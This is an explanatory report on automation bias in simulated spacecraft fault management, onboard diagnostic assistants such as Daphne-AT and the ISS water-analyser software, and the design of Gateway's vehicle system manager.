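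Most of the experiments below took place at the Berlin Institute of Technology and used AutoCAMS, a more automated version of the simulation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the task. Nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. For example, a valve may leak, block or stick open, or a sensor may fail. When a fault occurs, a red master alarm comes on and a timer starts. The participant must work out the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected gas by hand. If the repair was right, the alarm turns green and the software takes over again. If not, the alarm stays red and the participant must keep controlling the gas while looking for the real cause.

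The readings needed for a diagnosis are tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent history. The simulation hides each one until the participant clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. This is more awkward than a normal display, but it lets the researchers record which readings each person opened and when.

Participants must also write down the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. These smaller jobs compete for attention, as other work would on a spacecraft, and researchers can tell from slower or missed responses when the main task is taking up more of a person's capacity.

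The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis. They could then score checking as:

checking score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings

Someone who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%. Diagnosing the simplest faults requires two readings. The most complex also require two test actions, such as changing a setting and watching the result, because two different faults can look the same until someone intervenes.

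### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

When a decision aid fails, the crew can make two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem, such as an oxygen leak, because the aid didn't raise an alarm. A *commission error* is following the aid's advice when it is wrong, such as repairing a valve that the aid reports as blocked when the actual fault is a failed sensor.

Psychologists call the tendency behind both errors *automation bias*, which means relying on what the software reports instead of looking properly at the other evidence. *Complacency* means checking the software too little. A complacent person can work for months without an error if the software happens to be right, so researchers have to measure checking as well as mistakes.

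Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether training could reduce these errors. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, and warned them all that the aid might fail. Half practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each practice period how well they had detected faults. The other half practised with an aid that caught every fault.

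All of them then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice.

The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% making the error. The first group seems to have learned from one missed alarm what the other had learned during practice, but on a spacecraft the first missed alarm could be fatal.

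The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Training with missed alarms made no difference. An earlier experiment by the Berlin group, also with 24 people, had found the reverse pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them look at the cabin more often when no alarm was on.

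They conclude that training should include failures of every function an aid performs, and that omission and commission errors are independent, because students who made one were no more likely to make the other. The second conclusion is less certain, since 23 people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The conclusion about training is useful even without it, because a crew who have practised for a smoke detector that fails to sound may still believe an aid's wrong diagnosis of a valve.

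### Looking without seeing

Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment hadn't checked it fully, but about a fifth had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues ran two larger experiments to explain this.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that did different amounts of the work. After a day of training, each student worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone diagnosed faults by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups with aids used them in between. Each aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and got the 19th wrong.

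Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 11 had opened all of them.

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent more time on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right. They seem to have checked the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

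In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but gave no clear reason for following it anyway.

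This supports the idea of inattentive checking, though four people is not many, and their answers can be explained another way. Three of the four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had actually been much lower. They may have glanced at the number without taking it in, or they may have seen or remembered what they expected. Manzey and colleagues think the second explanation unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. But people misread unambiguous things when they expect something else, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart by questioning people after they have made the decision.

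NASA requires a decision aid to explain its recommendation, which gives the crew something to check but doesn't ensure that they take it in. A record that an astronaut opened the right display before approving an action is poor evidence that they checked the action. Asking astronauts to enter the critical reading might help, though it would take a few extra seconds, but these experiments didn't test that.

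### Were people better off without the aid?

It would be easy to conclude from these errors that the students should have worked by hand. The numbers from the 56-student experiment don't support that. Students without an aid got about 91% of diagnoses right in the middle three blocks. Those with an aid got nearly all of them right when the aid was right, and 57% right when it was wrong. Over the 19 faults, that gives:

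(18 × 100% + 1 × 57%) ÷ 19 ≈ 98%

By this count, the aid would have to be wrong about a fifth of the time before people did as badly with it as without it. The real figure is probably higher, because people would check more carefully once they had noticed a few mistakes.

An average like this gives every fault equal weight, even though some are more dangerous to the crew than others. A 98% average is not very reassuring if the aid is good at diagnosing routine valve faults but bad at diagnosing the rare fault that empties the cabin of air. The aid's designers need to know which diagnoses it gets wrong as well as how many.

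### What one failure does to trust

The 88-student experiment, first reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), also tested how people's experience of the aid affects their checking. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, while the other half saw it work correctly from the start. The aid later gave every student a wrong diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones.

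| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Followed it, no earlier mistake seen | Followed it, earlier mistake seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an earlier mistake reduced the overall error rate from about 20% to 4.5%. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a longer run to make people more careless, but among those who had seen no mistake, the results were slightly in the opposite direction. Two hours may be too short for such carelessness to develop.

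The students rated how much they trusted the aid. One mistake cut their ratings sharply, and the ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, students in the longer sessions who had seen the early mistake went on opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The experiment found no evidence that they took longer to decide.

This suggests that a crew can trust an aid and still check it, which is encouraging for training. It also suggests that asking astronauts how much they trust their software is a poor way to find out whether they check it.

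A broader review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concludes, however, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two results are compatible if training with failures reduces errors without eliminating them. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail still followed it the next time.

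### How much the software should do

The first AutoCAMS experiment to test whether giving the software less to do would reduce these errors found that it did not. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared three levels of help. At the lowest level, the software guided people through finding the fault themselves. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and advised how to recover. At the highest level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the person's approval or veto.

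In a tenth of the trials, the software's help failed completely. People who had been using the middle level of automation then slowed down more in identifying faults than those using the highest level. According to Lorenz and colleagues, people at the highest level did not have to carry out the recovery themselves while the software was working, so they spent more effort examining the fault and understood the system better when they had to manage alone.

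Ten years later, Manzey and colleagues got a different result with essentially the same task. All three of their aids gave a diagnosis. The second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the student approved.

| Aid | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
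| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

The third aid gave the best routine results, but some of its speed came from students checking less. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the students using the third had no other obvious reason to accept it about eight seconds sooner. For the most complex faults, they tended to open the readings but skip the test actions needed to be sure of the diagnosis. Students seemed less willing to do the more effortful checks when the software left them less work.

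The third aid's users also gained less from practice. When all the students went back to manual control at the end, those who had used the first two aids kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, while those who had used the third did slightly worse. The third group got worse only at the part of the job that the software had done for them, not at diagnosing faults.

Participants made commission errors at similar rates with all three aids. With 14 people in each group, a difference between five errors and seven is not meaningful, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate real difference.

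A design detail may explain the disagreement with Lorenz. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz's highest level of automation allowed a fixed time for a veto before the software acted. People gained nothing by hurrying, so they could use the wait to check the system. In the later experiment, the software acted as soon as the student approved, so skipping a check started the repair earlier. If that explanation is right, a short fixed delay might encourage better checking than an approval button. The delay would suit a slow oxygen fault but not a large leak, and if the crew were busy or asleep, the software would act without anyone having checked.

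The layout of the display may also matter. *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002), a follow-up with the same simulated spacecraft, found that bringing information together on the display improved both what people looked at and what they decided.

### Routine gains and losses after a breakdown

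Single experiments with a few dozen people were unlikely to settle how much to automate, so a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments from several fields, including AutoCAMS studies. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one variable rises or falls as another rises.

More automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34). People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to decline (−0.29). The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Engineers also use the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", which appears in a NASA-hosted lecture on why people sometimes can't cope when automation fails.

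These correlations measure how reliable the direction of an effect is, but not its size. A consistent loss of two seconds would score as highly as a consistent loss of two minutes. A spacecraft designer needs to know the sizes of the effects to weigh a small routine gain against a rare disaster.

The meta-analysis also found that the losses were worst when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The published figures suggest that only two of the experiments behind that number had measured performance after a breakdown, and both used AutoCAMS. One was the 56-student experiment above, and the other was a study of sleep loss by the same laboratory. Designers could apply the finding by letting the software diagnose faults and leaving the choice of action to the crew. That rule may well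 be right, but the correlation adds little to what the two experiments had already found.

The trade-off is also poorly suited to the sort of emergency that the space station's software handles. When a valve has to close within 30 seconds, there is no time to leave the choice of action to people. The trade-off is more useful for slower faults, where a crew has time to take part and so stay in practice.

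### Working through the night

In the sleep-loss experiment, the Berlin group had 32 engineering students each work one session in the daytime and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half used an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half used one that also carried out the repair if the student approved it. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis in the second session, which was the daytime one for half the students and the night one for the rest.

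Seven of 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis in the daytime, but one of 16 did at night. The tired students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the daytime, and took about three seconds longer to decide. They apparently knew they were impaired and compensated for it.

Compensating took more effort, by the participants' own account, and slowed their responses to the communication icon as the night went on. Those who had relied on the more capable aid also had much more trouble at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand. A tired crew might therefore be good at catching an automated aid's mistakes but struggle to manage after the aid fails.

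The result offers only limited reassurance about sleepy astronauts. The students had little else to do, had lost only one night's sleep and knew they were short of it. An astronaut may be short of sleep for weeks and stop noticing. The researchers also excluded people with a strong preference for evenings. Someone who has been awake all night is also in a different state from someone just woken by an alarm, as the Artemis II crew were.

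Compensation also depends on knowing that something is wrong, so it wouldn't protect a crew who hadn't noticed that they were short of oxygen.

Other researchers have used the simulation to test whether software could monitor the operator's condition. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* used physiological and performance data from people controlling the simulated cabin to model each person's mental load, then used the model to simulate a system that adapts how much it automates. The workload study that gives the cabin's target ranges did something similar with neural networks and electrical signals from the bodies of six people. On a spacecraft, this kind of monitoring would amount to a test of the operator's fitness, which NASA's override rules do not include.

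### From students to astronauts

Astronauts have more training than engineering students and better reasons to be careful, so they may make fewer of these errors, but expertise does not reliably prevent them. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Wrong advice from AI software has made radiologists of all experience levels significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. One study found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than less experienced ones.

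Spaceflight itself may not impair thinking much. *Human Cognitive Performance in Spaceflight and Analogue Environments* reviewed 11 studies of long flights (42 people in total) and 21 of shorter flights (70 people). The evidence neither strongly supported nor refuted specific mental deficits in orbit, probably because the samples were so small. Astronauts may have more trouble doing two things at once. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* cites studies in which astronauts got worse at steering a cursor while searching their memory, including during the first two weeks of a long flight, although another combination of tasks was no harder in space. A multitasking deficit would matter most here because complacency is most likely when several tasks compete for attention.

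The pace of the experiments is a bigger obstacle to applying their results. AutoCAMS produced a fault about every six or seven minutes, so the students were always in practice and expected the next one soon. On the space station, even responses to false fire alarms are usually months apart. A crew may go most of a mission without needing a particular diagnosis, and two-hour sessions can't show how that affects their checking. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years in real work, and that their experiments may underestimate how much manual skill people lose.

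The best evidence on longer gaps comes from an experiment that didn't include a comparable failure of the aid. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively on a simulated process, tested them for an hour, and retested 17 of them eight months later with no practice in between. They didn't find the general decline they had expected, but when faults were complex, people concentrated more on the main control task at the expense of the rest. Eight months is roughly the length of a flight to Mars, so the result is encouraging for skills learned before launch, though the eight people who didn't take the second test might have done worse.

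The aid in the experiments missed faults and misdiagnosed them, but the researchers did not test what happens when it repeatedly raises false alarms, the failure that station crews meet most often. Students could also always prove the aid wrong by opening the right readings, whereas controllers in the 2015 ammonia alarm had to interpret ambiguous evidence, a slight rise in pressure that the response to the alarm may have caused.

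Real crews have defences that the students lacked, including their own senses, handheld instruments and other people to ask. A second person helps only if they examine the readings themselves, and even then they may notice no more than the first person did if they already know the aid's diagnosis.

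## Diagnosing faults when Earth is minutes away

The students in the laboratory experiments could always find the readings they needed to identify a fault, because the researchers had chosen the faults in advance. On the space station, nobody foresaw some of the urgent faults, and a large team on Earth diagnoses them. A crew near Mars would have to start diagnosing a fault without that team, so NASA has tested software that puts some of the team's knowledge aboard the spacecraft.

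### What mission control does now

The station's equipment develops a fault that needs urgent diagnosis about 1.7 times a year, according to *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a presentation by a senior NASA scientist. Warnings, the second-highest class of alarm, occur about 29 times a year. Urgent problems were more frequent on the Apollo flights, which each lasted less than two weeks. Buckland (2022) counts 35 problems needing urgent diagnosis among the 362 anomalies in their mission reports, or about three per flight.

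At the station's rate, a three-year trip to Mars and back would bring about five urgent faults. If they strike at random, the chance of having none is:

e^(−1.7 × 3) ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

A Mars ship would be smaller than the station and have less to break. But it would be a new design, as Apollo was, while the station's weaknesses have had more than 25 years to show up.

According to Vera, the station's ground team has about 70 flight controllers, who work in three daily shifts and cover 22 specialities. Together they have about 660 years of console experience, and more than 30 engineers support them from a separate room. Parisi (2022) asks how a crew of four generalists could do what more than 80 experts do now.

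These experts watch the station's data, follow the crew through procedures, and advise them when a step gives an unexpected result. When a fault appears, they estimate how soon it will do harm and which further failure would be worst. They also ask whether a single cause could explain several symptoms, and what evidence would confirm it.

Written procedures can't fully replace this work because, in Vera's words, they are "one failure deep". Presumably each procedure is written for a single fault, with everything else still working. A crew following the procedure for a failed fan might try to start a backup that a second fault has already disabled.

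NASA treats the loss of this support as a formal risk, which Chen, Feldman and colleagues cover in a 2021 evidence report, *Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*. NASA's concern is that a crew may be unable to respond adequately to unforeseen critical malfunctions or carry out safety-critical procedures. A Mars crew would also get no supplies on the way, and after the first three or four weeks would need about a year to get home.

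Vera would leave everything that isn't urgent to controllers on Earth. The crew and their software would then need to diagnose only the faults that can't wait for a reply.

### Working five minutes from Earth

Vera (2022) notes that even a delay of 1.25 seconds each way kept Apollo's controllers from effectively overseeing problems that developed quickly. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes trials in 2012 in which NASA tested much longer delays in a mock habitat at Johnson Space Center.

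Four crews took part, each with a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. A control team with eight positions supported them. The crews worked through a two-hour schedule of about a dozen jobs, such as moving water between tanks and replacing air filters, while signals took either 50 or 300 seconds to travel each way.

In some runs, a crew member acted out a medical emergency. In others, a valve stuck fully open, and 45 minutes later a power converter shut off while the crew's display still showed its switch as on.

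The crews first worked much as station crews do, with voice calls, static procedures and alarms that reported only readings outside their limits. They then repeated the same type of run at the same delay with four additions:

- text messages
- electronic procedures that marked the current step
- a view of those procedures for controllers, so that they could follow the crew's progress
- a program that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure

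The diagnostic program used a model of how the electrical parts connect. If two devices lost power, it treated the parts that supplied both as possible causes. If a third device on the same cable still worked, the program ruled out the cable. It coloured each part on a diagram to show whether it was good, bad or suspect, and the crew could compare the diagram with live readings.

The program sent its recommended procedure to the electronic display, from which the crew could command the equipment. Engineers could also set the display to issue commands automatically. One participant said that the software "ran most of the procedure".

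With the station's methods, the crews' average workload rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one, on a ten-point scale where scores up to 3 are satisfactory. With the new tools, it fell slightly as the delay grew, though that drop could be due to chance. Crews and controllers both found coordination easier with the tools and harder at the longer delay. They also spent less time talking.

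The tools made almost no difference to how much work the crews finished. At the longer delay, crews completed about one fewer job, with or without the tools. Frank and colleagues think the participants tried harder. The habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's, so participants had attention to spare. The results therefore probably understate the effect of delay.

Practice may explain some of the improvement in workload, because the crews always used the new tools second and seem to have faced the same two equipment failures both times. But it doesn't easily explain why the tools helped most at the longer delay. The crews got all four additions at once, so it's impossible to tell which ones helped.

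A later exploratory study found a much larger effect. In *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025), mission controllers in a 21-day simulated mission completed every task when communication was in real time, but only 16.7% with a delay of 20 minutes each way. Since 16.7% is one in six, there may have been very few tasks. The delay was also four times as long as in the 2012 trials, and the study measured the controllers' tasks instead of the crew's.

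While they waited for Earth to reply, the crews in 2012 started other jobs and had to remember where they had left off. This makes it harder to check a diagnosis well, because automation bias is most likely when people handle several tasks at once.

One crew member finished the recommended procedure before the controllers confirmed that it was the right one. Because messages took ten minutes to travel to Earth and back, this saved a great deal of time, but the confirmation could not have prevented a mistake. A controller recalled "little need for us to do anything other than concur". A controller in that position may simply repeat the software's error, as may a second crew member who already knows the software's answer.

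### A water analyser on the station

The next trial took place on the space station, where astronauts took over much of the routine management of a device that measures organic carbon in drinking water. Controllers on Earth normally schedule its use, interpret its results and diagnose its faults. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* that the astronauts used new software to do these jobs 22 times over seven months.

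Because the device is critical, controllers still kept the official schedule and compared the crew's requests with their own. If the crew had a question, they were to consult the software before calling the ground.

The software read the data file from each three-hour analysis, checked whether the device had worked normally and recommended what to do next. Its recommendations were only advisory, so the crew could reject a task or request a different one.

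It looked for trouble in two ways. The first method compared new readings with 46 earlier runs. It treated six readings taken at the same moment as a point in space and measured how far that point was from the points recorded in normal runs:

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₆ − b₆)²]

Here *a* stands for the new readings and *b* for the normal ones, both scaled so that different units are comparable. If two readings differ from normal by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest match, the distance is 0.5. The software reported an anomaly when enough of the distances in a run were unusually large. This method can detect a problem that nobody has described in advance, but it can't identify the cause.

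The second method could identify a cause because it used a model of the device's parts and the ways each could fail. Suppose two pressure sensors give abnormal readings. Either an empty sample bag or a closed hose could explain both. If a valve's position shows that the device was set to draw water through the hose, the bag can't be responsible, so the software identifies the hose as the cause.

### What the accuracy figures hide

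The device usually worked, so even a program that always answered "normal" would have scored well. The last column of this table gives that program's score, calculated from the trial's results.

| Task | Correct answers | Score | Score for always answering "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: detecting anomalies | 52 of 59 | 88% | 88% |
| Software: detecting faults | 59 of 59 | 100% | 93% |
| Software: diagnosing faults | 57 of 59 | 97% | 93% |
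| Crew: judging whether the device worked normally | 14 of 15 | 93% | 73% |

The anomaly detector was more useful than its score suggests. It caught five of the seven runs that specialists considered abnormal, whereas a program that labeled every run "normal" would have caught none. But half of its ten alarms were false.

The 97% for diagnosis is more misleading, because most of the correct answers were for runs in which nothing had failed. The software detected all four faults but correctly diagnosed only two. With so few cases, its true success rate at diagnosing faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

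One wrong diagnosis came from a faulty container of chemical solution, a failure the model didn't include. The software blamed an empty sample bag, although that analysis had drawn its water through the hose instead of a bag. It recommended checking for water leaks, and so did the crew. They were right that the device had a problem but wrong about what to do next, so the crew's 14 out of 15 doesn't measure how well they diagnosed faults.

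In the other case, the software blamed the device's chiller for a high temperature, but a failure elsewhere on the station had made the cabin hot. The software had no cabin temperature reading, although its reference pages mentioned a hot cabin as a possible cause. An astronaut could have felt the heat or read a thermometer. This kind of mistake could be common in life support, where a single cooling fault can warm the cabin and disrupt equipment that is otherwise working properly.

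During the trial's first fault, the astronaut had a much better way to check the software's diagnosis. The device had stopped because a sample bag didn't contain enough water. The astronaut read the diagnosis, looked at the bag and saw that it was empty. The crew then told mission control what had happened and what to do next, without the repeated questions that controllers remembered from earlier cases.

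To check an alarm, the crew could look at graphs with the normal range shaded, explanations of what each graph should look like, and photographs and diagrams of the parts. But two of the six readings that the anomaly detector used weren't on any graph. If one of those had caused an alarm, the crew couldn't have seen why. Frank and colleagues conclude that a crew should be able to see all the data that the software uses.

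Processing on the onboard computers sometimes took six times as long as in ground tests, and the monitoring program stopped jobs that were still running. *HabSim-HMS*, a paper by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues about a simulated habitat, also lists limited onboard computing as a constraint on using artificial intelligence to replace support from Earth.

The trial covered only 183 of the station's roughly 170,000 data items and 277 of its roughly 13,000 known faults, counting those for some laptops that the crew also monitored. The crew spent at most ten minutes a week on it. The astronauts and controllers liked the software, but the preliminary results include no numerical ratings of workload or trust.

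### An assistant for life-support faults

Daphne-AT, an assistant developed at Texas A&M University, diagnoses faults in the life-support system. It monitors live readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then suggests causes and provides the procedure for dealing with them.

Most of Daphne-AT's answers come from a *knowledge graph*, a database that records how things are connected. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes one with several hundred entries and links. It connects parts of the life-support system to the ways they can fail, and those failures to procedures. The crew can question Daphne-AT by typing in ordinary language or using its displays, but they must carry out the repair themselves.

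The answers to the crew's questions mostly come from the same database as the diagnosis. If the database links a symptom to the wrong cause, asking for more detail may only produce a longer explanation of the same wrong diagnosis. The developers built the database largely from procedures NASA had already written for simulated missions, so it is best suited to faults that someone has foreseen.

After a pilot study with five people (Selva, 2021), the team ran a larger laboratory test, reported in *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025). Twelve graduate students dealt with five faults using the assistant, Daphne-AT, and five without it. With Daphne-AT, they solved more of the faults, took less time and reported a lower mental workload. Their overall awareness of the situation didn't change significantly, though they rated their understanding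 of it higher.

The results were different in HERA, a habitat at Johnson Space Center where NASA isolates crews to simulate long missions. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, lived there for 45 days each. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the assistant had no significant effect on how long they took to resolve faults.

This was disappointing after encouraging early results. The first crew had worked on six faults individually and six harder ones as a group, using the assistant for half of each set. In early 2022, Selva and colleagues reported that all their results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness.

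Selva thinks that training and experience partly explain the difference between the laboratory and HERA. The professionals had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults, and researchers can present only a limited number of faults. An assistant adds little when people already know the fault and its remedy.

That explanation is plausible, so HERA may have underestimated how much the assistant would help with a fault the crew had never seen. But a fault nobody has seen may also be missing from the knowledge graph. The assistant is most likely to help with faults that its developers knew about and that the crew never learned or have forgotten. There could be many of these, since a station has 13,000 faults and four people to remember them.

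Researchers also measured how much people trusted the assistant, using a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more trust. Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, reports the following averages:

| Setting | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 25.95 | 3.03 |
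| HERA, working as a group | 30.60 | 3.14 |

When working alone, the HERA participants seem to have trusted the assistant less than the students did. But the 4.7-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The scores also don't show whether people trusted the assistant when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong, as they would need to do to stay safe.

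### Whether explanations help

Dutta (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, lists several possible improvements to the assistant. It could explain its answers, take the initiative in a conversation, and combine its sensor data with what the crew tell it. Combining the two might have prevented the mistake about the chiller, if an astronaut had told the assistant that the cabin was hot.

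The team later tested the assistant's explanations in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026). People diagnosed simulated faults with two versions of the assistant. One described the likelihood of each cause in words, and the other gave numbers and a detailed justification. Some faults were much harder for the assistant to diagnose than others.

People did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. This is encouraging because an unfamiliar fault on a spacecraft is likely to have several possible causes. An assistant that reports a 55% chance of a blocked valve and a 40% chance of a failed sensor gives the crew a reason to test the sensor before touching the valve.

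The probabilities help only if the model includes the real cause. The station software could have calculated probabilities for a bag, a hose and a leak, and all of them would have been wrong because the faulty container wasn't on its list. A useful assistant would need to detect when none of its known causes fits the readings well. NASA requires a decision aid to notify the crew when such a problem is beyond its ability, but this is difficult to do for faults that nobody has imagined.

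An explanation can also make bad advice more persuasive. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that accurate explanations may build trust and make people more likely to follow an assistant's recommendations. That helps when the recommendation is right, but when it is wrong, a crew would be better off with an explanation that makes the mistake easy to find.

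### Language-model assistants

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can cover possibilities that its developers never entered in a database. Researchers have started testing such models with people on simulated missions. Vatavu and co-authors had seven participants try Harmony, a model that gives technical help when Earth is out of reach.

The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) describes an experiment with a more informative design. The crew of a simulated Mars mission performed a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with human support delayed by ten minutes, and with both the chatbot and the delayed support. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether a chatbot helps a crew that already has delayed support from people on Earth.

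Both experiments tested the software as a source of advice for people doing a task, not as a controller of life support.

A language model that can only give advice can't close a valve by mistake, but that restriction doesn't help much if a crew with no other source of expertise does whatever the model recommends. Daphne-AT's errors are limited to the contents of a database that engineers can inspect. A language model might suggest the faulty container that the station software missed, but it might also describe a convincing fault that the equipment can't have.

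### Advice that four people can check

The case for giving a crew this kind of software is still strong. Without it, a crew of four would face about five urgent faults with only their own knowledge, and at the longest delay they would wait 44 minutes for a reply from Earth. The laboratory results suggest that people with little experience of a fault do better with help. The crew also couldn't check everything by hand, because nobody could keep track of 170,000 data items.

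However, the more knowledge the software contains, the harder it is for the crew to tell when it is wrong. On the station, controllers with years of experience could correct the diagnosis of the water analyser. Near Mars, the crew would be using the software in place of those controllers.

A crew can check the software's diagnosis without knowing as much as the software, provided it gives them something simple to look at. The astronaut who looked at the empty bag didn't have to understand how the software had reached its answer. An assistant could routinely make such checks possible by naming a quick test that would come out differently if its diagnosis were wrong. For the overheated chiller, it could have prompted the crew to read the cabin temperature. Vera similarly describes the crew's role as sensors and as people who suggest explanations.

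If there is time, the crew can also get a second opinion from Earth. If the fans failed in a cabin like Gateway's living module, the 2.4 hours that two people had in the simulation would allow three exchanges with Earth, even at the longest Mars delay. While they waited, the crew could move apart and set up a portable fan, leaving any repair that would be hard to undo until controllers had replied.

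A fast leak leaves no time to consult Earth, so the crew would have to act on the software's diagnosis or their own. They would start with a step they can easily reverse, such as putting on spacesuits.

If designers connected the diagnosis directly to the equipment, a wrong diagnosis would start the wrong response, perhaps before anyone had read it. Vera includes the ability to inhibit onboard automation among the technologies that a Mars crew still needs. To use it well, the crew would have to know which automatic responses depend on a diagnosis they doubt, and be able to stop those without switching off the rest.

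## The Gateway station's vehicle system manager

On a ship bound for Mars, the automatic responses that a crew might need to inhibit would be part of the software that runs the whole vehicle. NASA spent several years developing such software, called the vehicle system manager, for Gateway, a small station meant to orbit the Moon. It had to run the station alone for months and then work alongside a crew. NASA halted Gateway in March 2026, before launching any of it, so the evidence comes from design papers and laboratory tests.

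### A station that would usually be empty

Gateway would have housed up to four people for about 30 days at a time. In *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Badger, Strawser and Claunch expected the station to be empty for 11 months of the year, and for up to three years at a stretch. On the International Space Station, people restart the equipment that a false fire alarm has switched off, but only software could do that on an empty station out of contact with Earth.

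NASA required Gateway to operate for up to 21 days without communication from the ground when nobody was aboard (Frank, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). A station near the Moon would rarely lose contact for that long. NASA set the requirement to rehearse for Mars, and sized the station's data storage for the same 21-day gap (Anderson, Fuller and Olansen, 2023, *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration*).

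*Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) lists four jobs for the vehicle system manager: carrying out the mission timeline, managing resources, handling faults, and controlling the vehicle as a whole. The version at launch would have handled faults fully but planned only as much as fault handling required. The 21 days were a goal for the final version.

Navigation would have limited this independence at first. Gateway needed regular updates from Earth to maintain its orbit, and generating them aboard was only a possible upgrade. The first version might therefore have kept the air and power running during a long loss of contact while the station drifted off course.

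### A strict chain of command

The vehicle system manager sat at the top of a hierarchy. Below it, each module had its own manager, and below that were controllers for subsystems such as power and life support. Each level solved the problems it could and passed the rest up. Commands travelled down through the same levels, so the top level coordinated the modules without operating their equipment directly.

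Badger and colleagues give an example in which a circuit trips and cuts the power to an instrument that analyses cabin air. The life-support controller detects that the instrument has stopped, but can't determine whether it has broken or lost power. The power controller has a record of the tripped circuit. Both report to the module's manager, which puts life support on standby while the power controller tries to reset the circuit.

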